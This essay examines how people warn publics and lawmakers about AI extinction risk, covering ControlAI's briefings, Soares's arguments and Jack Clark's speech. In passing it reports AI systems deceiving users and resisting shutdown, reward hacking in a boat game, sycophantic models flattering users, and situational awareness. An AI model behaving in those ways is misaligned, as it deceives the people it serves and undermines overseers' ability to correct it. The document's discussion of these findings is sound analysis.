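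A definition for agents might be: "An AI agent is a computer program that people give a goal and access to tools, such as email or a web browser, and that then works out the steps by itself." This keeps the institute's emphasis on human choices, since somebody sets the goal and grants the access. It also makes clear how things could go wrong without anyone intending it. A survey could test fairly cheaply whether people would understand it better than the old definition.

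### Wording a concrete message

These experiments together support a particular kind of concreteness. Compare "AI could entrench inequality" with the following:

"A police department uses software to decide where to send patrols. The software learns from past arrests. Officers made more arrests in some neighbourhoods partly because more of them patrolled there, so the software sends even more patrols there. The council can require an independent check for this problem before the city buys such software."

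The second message explains a cause, includes a decision people made, and offers a remedy. The FrameWorks research gives some reason to expect that this will help readers understand the problem better. Judging by Ward's study, adding the story of a real resident whom officers keep stopping would probably make readers slightly more worried. A speaker who goes on to discuss catastrophe need not fear that the audience will stop caring about the resident, because Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of that.

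The gains are likely to be small. Even the clearest effect of the catastrophe headlines was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. Ward's gain was much smaller, at 0.06 points, and the differences in the FrameWorks surveys were mostly between 2% and 7%. A single message that shifts opinion this little can still matter if millions of people hear it and the effect lasts, but these experiments measured the effect within minutes.

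The evidence is also much better for bias than for loss of control. A warning about an AI system that escapes supervision could follow the same pattern by explaining who gave the system access, what it did and which safeguard would have stopped it. But none of these experiments compared such a warning with an abstract one about the same risk, so anyone who rewrites the extinction argument in concrete terms is, for now, relying on research about patrols, deepfakes and headlines.

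## Telling lawmakers about extinction in plain words

Nate Soares thinks people who fear that AI could kill everyone should stop looking for a gentler way to say so. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), published a few months before the book came out in September 2025, he accused many of his allies of cowardice, particularly those who work on policy in Washington. He wrote that they worried about extinction but talked to officials about milder dangers.

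Soares means the content of a message, not its tone, so a speaker can name the danger politely and tell a senator there is no need to agree. He objects when someone whose real fear is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, tells officials only that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. The same sentence would be fine from a speaker whose main fear is terrorism. By this standard, even an accurate, vivid and popular translation fails if it hides what the speaker believes.

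### Shame, small requests and a book's endorsements

Soares argues that listeners treat an idea as shameful if the person presenting it seems ashamed of it. They are more likely to take extinction seriously if the speaker presents it as a serious threat that many experts recognise. An awkward conversation about extinction is therefore poor evidence that the subject puts people off, since the speaker may have caused the awkwardness. Soares suspects that many advocates expect the subject to put people off because they are uncomfortable with it themselves.

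Soares's favourite example is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and described superintelligence wiping out humanity, starting perhaps within three years.

Soares thinks that when advocates warn of extinction but request only a reporting requirement, lawmakers doubt that the advocates believe their own warning. Lawmakers find the request "fishy" and look for another motive. He adds that milder topics use up scarce meeting time, and that an advocate who spent last year on biological weapons will be less credible when they return to say that everyone may die.

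This step is weaker than the first. People who expect a climate catastrophe also campaign for modest fuel standards, and few listeners conclude that these campaigners don't believe in climate change. A small request looks suspicious mainly when the speaker presents it as the solution. An advocate can avoid that by saying the request is a first step.

Soares's last piece of evidence is the praise his book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well. Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment.

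The endorsements are good evidence that a blunt message doesn't repel every serious person. They are weaker evidence about lawmakers, whom Soares's critics in Washington have to persuade. Some members of Congress praised the book to him in private, but at the time of the essay none would do so publicly. They may have agreed with him and still judged that saying so publicly would hurt them in some way.

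### Two readings of a Californian bill

Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047 disagree about the bill, a measure on catastrophic AI risk that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include regulations strong enough to prevent it. The drafters did not take this advice, and the legislature weakened the text further before passing it. Soares describes the result as more or less a duty to file annual safety reports, but this understates the bill, which would also have required safety testing.

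The friend took the veto as proof that the advice was wrong, reasoning that the bill was already slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law. Soares thought the bill had failed because nobody understood what it was for. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both were discussing AI as an ordinary young industry, not as a threat to human survival.

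Soares concedes that the veto fits both readings, but his footnote contains evidence against the one he favors. Vance later read the scenario *AI 2027*, and an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A politician can evidently understand the danger and still make the argument about China.

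In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one critic asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that he remembered expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he said hindsight might have changed his memory. If he remembers correctly, he and his friend agree that the stronger bill was less likely to pass but disagree about what the bill was meant to achieve.

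California's 2025 law supports the friend on the narrower point, since a milder bill passed a year after the stronger one failed. But AI had advanced and politicians' views had shifted by then, so this doesn't prove that the milder bill would have passed in 2024. The friend has a similar reservation about the book's endorsements, which came as a surprise in 2025, because the same courage might not have worked in 2023.

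### What the audience finds obvious

Soares advised people to share their concerns as if these were obvious and sensible. A commenter named Buck agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, or is an ideologue who has lost track of what other people believe. They will also find it harder to ask, "why do you think that?" Buck prefers to tell people which claims are easier to accept, such as that AI will matter enormously, and which are harder, such as that an AI system might want to take what people have.

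This is a sound objection, and Soares largely accepted it. He said he didn't want anyone to fake certainty or condescend. He was thinking of specialists who argue among themselves over whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 90%, then answer an elected official so hesitantly that they convey only doubt. He argued that specialists on both sides could confidently say that companies are building superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

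Another commenter, speaking for the 25% camp, would not go further and say that it "should stop", because at those odds a badly designed halt could make things worse. The commenter compared the slogan to that of the Iranian leftists who were sure the Shah had to go but had not considered what might replace him. Soares's principle would require this person to voice that reservation. A movement whose members speak plainly will therefore not have a single message to repeat, since their beliefs differ and some of them are hesitant.

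An organiser who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a protest group, offered some practical evidence for Soares's view. The organiser used to believe that people who joined over other issues would come to care about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when PauseAI got its material into "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group of 80,000 people, it got no response. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now wants the group to emphasise extinction in everything it does, including protests about narrower matters such as a company's broken safety commitment.

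These failures are a problem for the spillover argument, which depends on people joining over a present harm before moving on to a greater one. But the evidence is one organiser's account of a few attempts, and artists may have ignored PauseAI because it was clearly focused on something else.

### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

The largest trial of plain speaking with lawmakers took place in Britain, where ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, began meeting parliamentarians in September 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez led the work and, as she writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only their staff attended the other 14. About 42% of the sample were members of the House of Commons,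 35% sat in the House of Lords, and 22% belonged to the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

ControlAI asked each of them to support a statement of three short paragraphs:

1. Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the chief executives of major AI firms say that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".
2. Specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, boosts growth, innovation and public services, but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".
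3. The UK can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed ControlAI's text containing the word "extinction" by February 2026, and 125 had by early May. When ControlAI showed a draft to several members and staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text with that word in it, and García Martínez admits that at times she believed them. Their pessimism was reasonable, and extinction did later come last in the October 2025 ranking of messages by the American public.

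The prediction was wrong. The most likely reason lawmakers and survey respondents reacted so differently is the setting. A respondent sees a sentence or two about extinction beside three competing messages and moves on, while a parliamentarian gets a 45-minute meeting, a list of eminent names and the chance to ask what García Martínez calls "silly questions".

### One in three, or nearly one in two

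Two published rates describe how often a briefing led to a signature. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, gives the first. The second comes from an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, who compared the campaign with eight others. They are not fully independent of ControlAI. They disclose that some of its staff helped to found the group they belong to, and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

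| | García Martínez's first report | Assessment by lgonza and a co-author |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2024 to mid-May 2025 | Up to 5 May 2026 |
| Who counts | Lawmakers who met ControlAI and heard a clear request | Politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI |
| Who is left out | Not specified | Anyone who signed without a meeting or before it began |
| Share who signed | 1 in 3 | 48.5% |

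The two rates differ partly because they are defined differently. Someone who signs by email and then comes to a meeting could raise or lower the first rate, depending on how ControlAI counted, but doesn't affect the second. The exclusions also affect how to interpret the total of 125 signatories. If 160 meetings were each with one new politician, a rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures, and about 47 of the signatories would have signed by another route. Dividing 125 by 160 would therefore greatly overstate how often meetings led to signatures.

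Timing probably explains more. If both rates measured the same thing, about 23 of the first 70 politicians signed, and about 54 of the next 90 (60%) must have signed to bring the total to 78. Some people from the early meetings may have signed months later, which would raise the second figure even if the later briefings were no more persuasive.

García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to go first. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began to introduce colleagues, and constituents wrote in with ControlAI's email tool. Members who signed at that stage had seen dozens of respected names on the list, so their signatures are weaker evidence of the message's effect than the early ones.

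She describes this later growth as faster and faster, which may be true of speeches and debates but isn't true of the signatures. ControlAI gained seven or eight signatures a month on average until it passed 100 in December 2025, then about five a month over the next five months. By early 2026 the group was also arguing for a ban, and it has briefed lawmakers in the United States, Canada and Germany, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. It may therefore have had less time for the British statement.

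### How much the briefings translate

ControlAI keeps the word "extinction", but García Martínez introduces it by quoting the 2023 extinction statement and handing over the list of people who signed it. She explains who the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of the companies that build the most advanced systems. One parliamentarian, reading down the list, remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." García Martínez says that if she opened by claiming that AI poses an extinction risk, the parliamentarian would ask, "How so?", and she would have to prove it from scratch as an adviser from an unfamiliar campaign group.

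Citing the signed statement already translates the warning into something a lawmaker can check. Lawmakers cannot check whether AI will kill everyone, but they can check who signed. The list of signatories is strong evidence that the worry is not confined to cranks, but much weaker evidence that it is correct. The signatories also endorsed less than Soares believes. They called the risk a global priority, but did not say that everyone will die. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, could have signed the statement.

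Some parliamentarians suspect company heads of exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern. She answers that Hinton left Google so that he could speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

The statement's second paragraph moves from extinction to national security, which legislatures already have committees and ministers for. It also distinguishes superintelligence from medical and scientific AI, so a lawmaker can sign without seeming to oppose growth or better hospitals.

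Much of the meeting is about present systems. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to. García Martínez explains this with the phrase "AI is grown, not built". People write ordinary software line by line, but developers of modern AI feed data to a network that adjusts itself, and even they understand little of the result. She quotes Amodei's guess that "maybe" they understand 3% of how the systems work. She shows that deception has happened using experiments by Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, and a newspaper article about them that a member can keep.

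Such facts help with listeners who find AI unimpressive. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" She jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. The backflip may persuade these listeners, but unlike the deception experiments, it is not evidence about extinction.

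She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety before the public uses them. If AI is similarly dangerous, the same rule should apply. The comparison is easy to follow, though the conversation can drift from AI to bridges. Many listeners may not realise that if nobody can demonstrate that a superintelligent system is safe, the rule amounts to the ban that ControlAI wants.

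Some objections rest on beliefs that lawmakers reveal only when García Martínez asks. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any unacceptable project, because "that is what boards are for". Others think that a system has to be conscious or evil before it can scheme, which she corrects early. The FrameWorks Institute's longer definition, which calms people by telling them that AI isn't conscious, would make her job harder.

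Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian stopped García Martínez and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The statement is one answer, and members can also ask ministers questions, write articles or speak in debates. She now mentions such steps earlier, so that people don't leave feeling they can do nothing about a huge problem.

When ControlAI talks to lawmakers, it keeps its conclusion about extinction unchanged and puts nearly all of the argument leading up to it into plain words. This approach differs from a campaign about jobs or children mainly in stating the conclusion from the start, which makes it easier to be consistent. García Martínez says she gives every party the same message because members who compare notes would soon discover if she didn't.

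### What a signature is worth

The published rates cover only people who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI approached many parliamentarians without an introduction and followed up persistently, which brought in some who had no previous interest in AI, but others could still decline. If ten members were invited, two accepted and one signed, the campaign would have persuaded half of those it met but a tenth of those it approached. The 125 signatories are fewer than one in ten of the UK's parliamentarians.

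Signing is a small commitment, since a supporter casts no vote and spends no money. The wording is also careful. In the sentence that mentions "extinction", members state only that certain eminent people have called the risk a priority, which is true whether or not the risk is real. They make the claim about security themselves, but end by asking a government to keep its promise. García Martínez says that signatories "acknowledged the concern" about extinction, which is about as much as the text supports.

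The assessment by lgonza and a co-author rates signing ControlAI's statement as a "high" commitment, the same rating it gives Zero Hour, a campaign that asks parliamentarians to back a particular climate bill. That seems generous for a statement that names no bill. By their figures, ControlAI recruited 125 parliamentarians in 16 months, while Zero Hour took about five and a half years to reach 246. But they count ControlAI's progress from December 2024, and counting from García Martínez's first briefings would make it 20 months. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, won over 87 members of the Commons in about a year, roughly twice as many as ControlAI had after a longer period. However, ControlAI started with a much stranger subject and no famous backers, and its first signatories had some reason to fear ridicule.

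ControlAI reports its own results, and García Martínez, who wants others to copy her methods, has a reason to remember the good meetings. This matters less for the total than for the rates, because the group publishes its supporters' names and anyone can check them. Parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez ignores compliments and counts signatures, introductions and offers to host events.

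A lawmaker can sign a warning about extinction from AI and still not be ready to legislate. According to the same assessment, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman in the US, was the only sitting legislator in the world to have signed such a statement before ControlAI began. He had also described himself as "freaked out" by advanced systems. But in Politico's 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, Lieu said that being scared wasn't enough to legislate. He first wanted someone to identify "the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop".

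Some British supporters have since taken steps that require more commitment. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven colleagues from three parties co-sponsored it. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 members of the two Houses wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for his support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that they included 15 former ministers. Asking for a ban goes well beyond the original statement, so the letter is better evidence of conviction. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

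The briefings were only part of the reason. García Martínez herself mentions the visible pace of AI development, and says sexualised deepfakes made members doubt that existing law was adequate. By September, AI systems had also broken into real organisations. On 19 November, Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Before it, he spoke first of AI systems "hacking companies and breaching government systems", and then of an engineer's warning about an existential threat (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Eleven days after the debate, Burnham told MPs that a "new conversation about AI" was starting. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that he was quoting from a letter he had just received from the government's AI Security Institute, about companies using AI to build their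 next models.

Lawmakers may raise the subject of extinction without being briefed on it. At a US congressional roundtable in April 2026, members began airing their anxieties and the discussion turned existential, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Min. They also had concrete worries, including that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data and that an AI system might refuse, on moral grounds, to let soldiers use lethal force. Some of the parliamentarians who signed in Britain may also have been worried about extinction already, in which case ControlAI gave them an occasion to say so.

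### An audience at Harvard

Soares presented his argument at a public book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both questionnaires.

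The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which was about the smallest change possible because people chose from seven ranges and the middle ones were 20 points wide. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

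People who knew less about the subject moved further.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The top row is encouraging for Soares, because a blunt message is supposed to put newcomers off, and none of these 15 lowered their estimate. The bottom row reflects only two experts changing their minds, so it could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have benefited more from the counterarguments. They also asked about familiarity only after the talk, and people it had just impressed might have remembered knowing less beforehand than they really did.

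Because the survey had no control group, it cannot separate the effect of the argument from the effect of spending an hour thinking about AI, or of wanting to agree with a speaker who is still in the room. Forty people answered the first questionnaire but not the second, and those who disliked the talk may have been more likely to leave. The audience was also unusual, since half of it put the danger at around 50% or higher before Soares spoke, and people with no interest in the subject presumably did not come.

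Even a perfect measurement of this talk's effect would not settle Soares's dispute with his colleagues in Washington, because nobody at Harvard heard a milder version for comparison. A fair test would randomly assign lawmakers' staff to one of two briefings of equal length by the same speaker. One would open with extinction, and the other with biological weapons or a recent break-in. The researchers would record which staff asked for a second meeting and, some months later, whether the lawmakers they work for had taken any action on AI risk.

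## Jack Clark's speech and the charge of fear-mongering

Soares wanted people who are afraid of AI to say so openly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did so in a speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California, in October 2025. He published the speech on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

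**Regulatory capture** happens when a company turns the rules that should restrain it to its own advantage. **Fear-mongering** means raising alarm beyond what the evidence supports, or for the speaker's own gain. A warning can be accurate or exaggerated whether or not the speaker has a product to sell.

Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He did not, in either remark, dispute anything Clark had said about AI. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei had published a long rebuttal and that the investor Reid Hoffman had called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Hoffman's firm has invested in Anthropic, and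 Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so listeners heard few disinterested opinions from either side.

Other listeners found the speech less alarming. The journalist Ingram (2025) wrote in *Should we be afraid of AI?* that Clark had reached no firm conclusion about whether the danger was imminent.

### A child in a dark room

As a child, Clark would see shapes in his dark bedroom and take them for creatures. When he turned on the light, they were a pile of clothes on a chair, a bookshelf or a lampshade. In the speech, he compares humanity to that child and the planet to the room, but this time the light shows that the creatures are real: they are today's AI systems and the ones to come.

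The image conveys that AI is strange and that people should look at it closely instead of hiding from it. It also keeps part of the abstract argument about losing control, because Clark is saying that developers can't fully explain or predict the systems they make. García Martínez makes much the same point when she tells lawmakers that AI is "grown, not built".

But the image doesn't show how the creature would hurt anyone. A listener can recognise the child's fear but has no event or measurement to check, so the story, though vivid, does little to put the risk in practical terms.

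Clark had used a more concrete comparison six months earlier. In a passage Willison (2025) quoted, he imagined Ford publishing a paper on the long-term problems of its cars, including the "car as an adversary". Asked to explain, Ford says it can't rule out a car starting to run over crowds of people. Clark was exaggerating for comic effect, but this version has a manufacturer, a product and a victim, and most listeners already expect carmakers to prevent such things. The dark room has no manufacturer, and its creature is "of our own creation", which spreads the responsibility from a few companies to everyone.

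The story also undermines Clark's case in one respect. The child mistook clothes for monsters because the room was dark. Clark says the light is now on, but later he describes himself "staring at it in the dark" and "sure it is coming to life". A sceptic could answer that Clark is in the same position as the child.

Clark leaves little room for sceptics. He says that many people "desperately want to believe" AI is harmless, that some spend "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade others, and that "you are guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real". But some people have reached the opposite view through reasoning. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Clark questioned the motives of those who disagreed with him, and Sacks then questioned Clark's.

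### The boat and other evidence

Clark's best evidence comes from 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI and the company trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat never finished the race. It kept circling in the middle of the course, hitting a barrel worth many points, bouncing off walls and catching fire.

An example with invented numbers shows why training can lead to this. If finishing the race earns 1,000 points once and the barrel gives 50 points every ten seconds, a boat that keeps circling matches the finisher's score after 200 seconds and then passes it. The developers wanted the boat to win, but they rewarded points, and circling earned more of them.

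The story of the burning boat is a good way to explain to a general audience that a capable system may pursue a target in ways nobody intended. Clark and Amodei published a recording of the game, and a listener can understand the story without any opinion about whether machines have minds. But the story doesn't convey the danger, since a burning boat in a game harms nobody.

Clark returns to the danger by arguing that the boat is no different from a chatbot trained to be helpful. The flaw may be similar, but it is obvious to anyone watching the boat on screen, while a chatbot's mistake can look like good service. Clark has a friend who, during manic episodes, announces that he will apply to work in Antarctica or sell all his things and drive out of state. Clark tells him to sleep on it, but thinks an AI system would tell him he was absolutely right.

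That is only an anecdote, but Clark summarised better evidence later in the same newsletter. In a study from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. People who received flattering answers about a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated those answers 9% higher in quality.

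Clark's newest evidence came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. The company's tests showed a jump in signs of "situational awareness", meaning that the model sometimes acted as though it knew what it was. Clark compares this to a hammer that comes off a factory line and remarks that it is a hammer. He says in a preface that his fears and policy ideas don't depend on whether AI is really self-aware, because developers can't fully explain or predict the behaviour in either case.

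He doesn't keep to this in the speech. He says AI already helps write the tools and training systems for its successors and is "increasingly self-aware". He concludes that it will "surely eventually" think for itself about how it might want to be designed. Anthropic's tests show how a model behaves, but they are far from showing that a future model will have wishes about its own design.

### Four questions about an alarming message

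A critic who calls a warning fear-mongering may be making any of four complaints, and a listener can check each one separately:

1. Does the claim go further than the evidence?
2. Does the speaker leave out the uncertainty?
3. Does the speaker gain from the alarm?
4. Does the speaker leave the audience with nothing to do?

Clark's evidence supports most of his claims about present AI systems. He goes beyond it when he calls AI "a real and mysterious creature" and when he predicts what it will surely think about.

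Clark admits that "success isn't certain", that self-improving AI does not yet exist, and that AI doesn't think about its own design today. He never says that catastrophe is likely or gives a date for it. But these qualifications are in the argument, and a listener is more likely to remember the image. Some of them also add little. Clark says he can't rule out that AI will one day want to influence its own design, but people can't rule out a great many things, and that alone is a weak reason for fear.

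The complaint that Clark gives listeners nothing to do is mostly unfair. If they worry about jobs, he tells them to force AI companies to share economic data. If they worry about mental health and child safety, he wants companies to have to monitor their platforms and share what they find. He also wants companies to have to publish details of any misaligned AI. Each demand addresses a worry that many people already have. But Clark doesn't explain how to force a company to do anything, and he names no bill or agency. The demands also seem small compared with the threat, since publishing data about a dangerous AI doesn't restrain it.

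Of the four questions, Sacks raised only whether Clark gains from the alarm. The speech contains a little support for his charge. Clark says that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that some crisis will surely come. He is arguing that governments should have good information before it does, but out of context he sounds like a lobbyist waiting for a crisis. A critic who wants real evidence of gain has to look at Anthropic's business and the rules it wants.

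### Regulatory capture

Fear of AI can help a large company if it leads to rules that smaller competitors struggle to afford. If a new law required safety tests that cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The large company may welcome the law even if the danger is imaginary.

A rule can also favour a company that already does what the rule requires. Anthropic already published safety test results, so a duty to publish them would be easier for it to meet than for a rival that had never run the tests. Anthropic would have that advantage even if the duty were a good idea, so whom a law covers is a better test of motive. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk applies to the leading AI developers, which makes it poor evidence of a plan to crush start-ups.

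Sacks, by then chair of the president's council of science advisers, repeated the charge a year later, after Amodei called for slower AI development. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He wanted companies to face product liability, which makes them pay for damage their products cause, and opposed a government approval system. He also said "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

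Sacks had a point, because a company that thinks its work could kill everyone can stop without anyone's permission. But if one company stops and its rivals carry on, it loses its lead and the danger barely falls. A sincere company would therefore want a joint agreement, but so would one that wanted a cartel, so we can't tell a company's motive from the request alone. Liability also has a gap, because a court can order compensation for a faulty product but nobody could sue after human extinction.

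On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block training. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Sacks again called this regulatory capture. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) replied that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because people can download and alter them. That risk is a reason to regulate some small models, but it doesn't make the rules cheaper for start-ups.

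Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. This is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, because the company had to give something up. But six weeks is short, and a delay is easier for a company that is ahead.

Some critics who want strict regulation also worry about regulatory capture. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Making every company slow down equally would preserve the leader's advantage. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that Trump was foolish to say no regulation was needed, but that the solution shouldn't be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) argues that letting AI's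 builders decide how to govern it is a more immediate danger than extinction.

These writers share Sacks's suspicion that AI companies are trying to write their own rules, but not his conclusion. If the suspicion is right, lawmakers can have someone else write the rules rather than have none.

### Advertising by alarm

The other charge about motive is that frightening claims help sell the product. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) applies the word to companies that promote their technology's power through exaggerated self-criticism.

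Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about AI's dangers help to sell it, whether or not anyone intends them to. Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies, so the companies have to seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he writes. He also accepts that the risks may be real.

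Clark's speech fits this description in places. He predicts that AI will go farther than almost anyone expects and says that AI companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on that prediction in one year. This could appeal to investors. But buyers might be put off by his other claims, that AI companies don't fully understand their product, that it flatters people who need to be contradicted, and that it resembles a boat that keeps setting itself on fire.

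Jones complains that journalists repeat round numbers, such as a 10% chance of extinction, without asking for evidence. This criticism is about accuracy, so it is fair whatever the motives of the people giving the numbers. But Jones is careless with evidence himself. He writes that companies once predicted a "blue-collar bloodbath", when the well-known headline about Amodei's jobs forecast was about white-collar work. He also says there is no evidence of AI improving itself, although Clark had described an early form of it a year before. Jones agrees that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. He objects mainly to who is giving the warnings and how they give them.

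In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2026) replies that all such stories are "clearly false". He notes that experts outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Some people have risked or given up a lot of money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions.

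The heads of the AI companies were worried about the technology's risks before they had anything to sell. Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. This history makes it hard to believe he invented the danger, or the idea of a joint slowdown, to protect Anthropic.

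Alexander's evidence is strong against the claim that the fear is fake, but he also treats it as an answer to the charge of regulatory capture. A person can sincerely fear AI for thirteen years and still favour the version of a law that suits their company, because business owners often find it easy to believe that what is good for their business is good for everyone.

### What a motive does to a warning

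Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. If a company that sells smoke alarms tells a homeowner that their house is on fire, the house may still be burning. But the homeowner has less reason to believe the company than to believe a neighbour, because the company might say so even if there were no fire.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and then hears a warning. Any speaker would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, but speakers differ in how often they would warn if it weren't.

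| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger isn't real | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 10% | 50% |
| Gains from alarm | 60% | 14% |
| Would warn equally often either way | 90% | 10% |

In the first row, the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 such cases, and the speaker warns in 90 of those 100. The speaker also warns in 90 of the other 900, so half of the warnings are true. A speaker who gains from alarm gives 540 false warnings for the same 90 true ones. Even the last speaker's warning doesn't push the estimate below the initial 10%. A listener who discovers a motive should move back towards their earlier belief, but has no reason to conclude that the danger is unreal.

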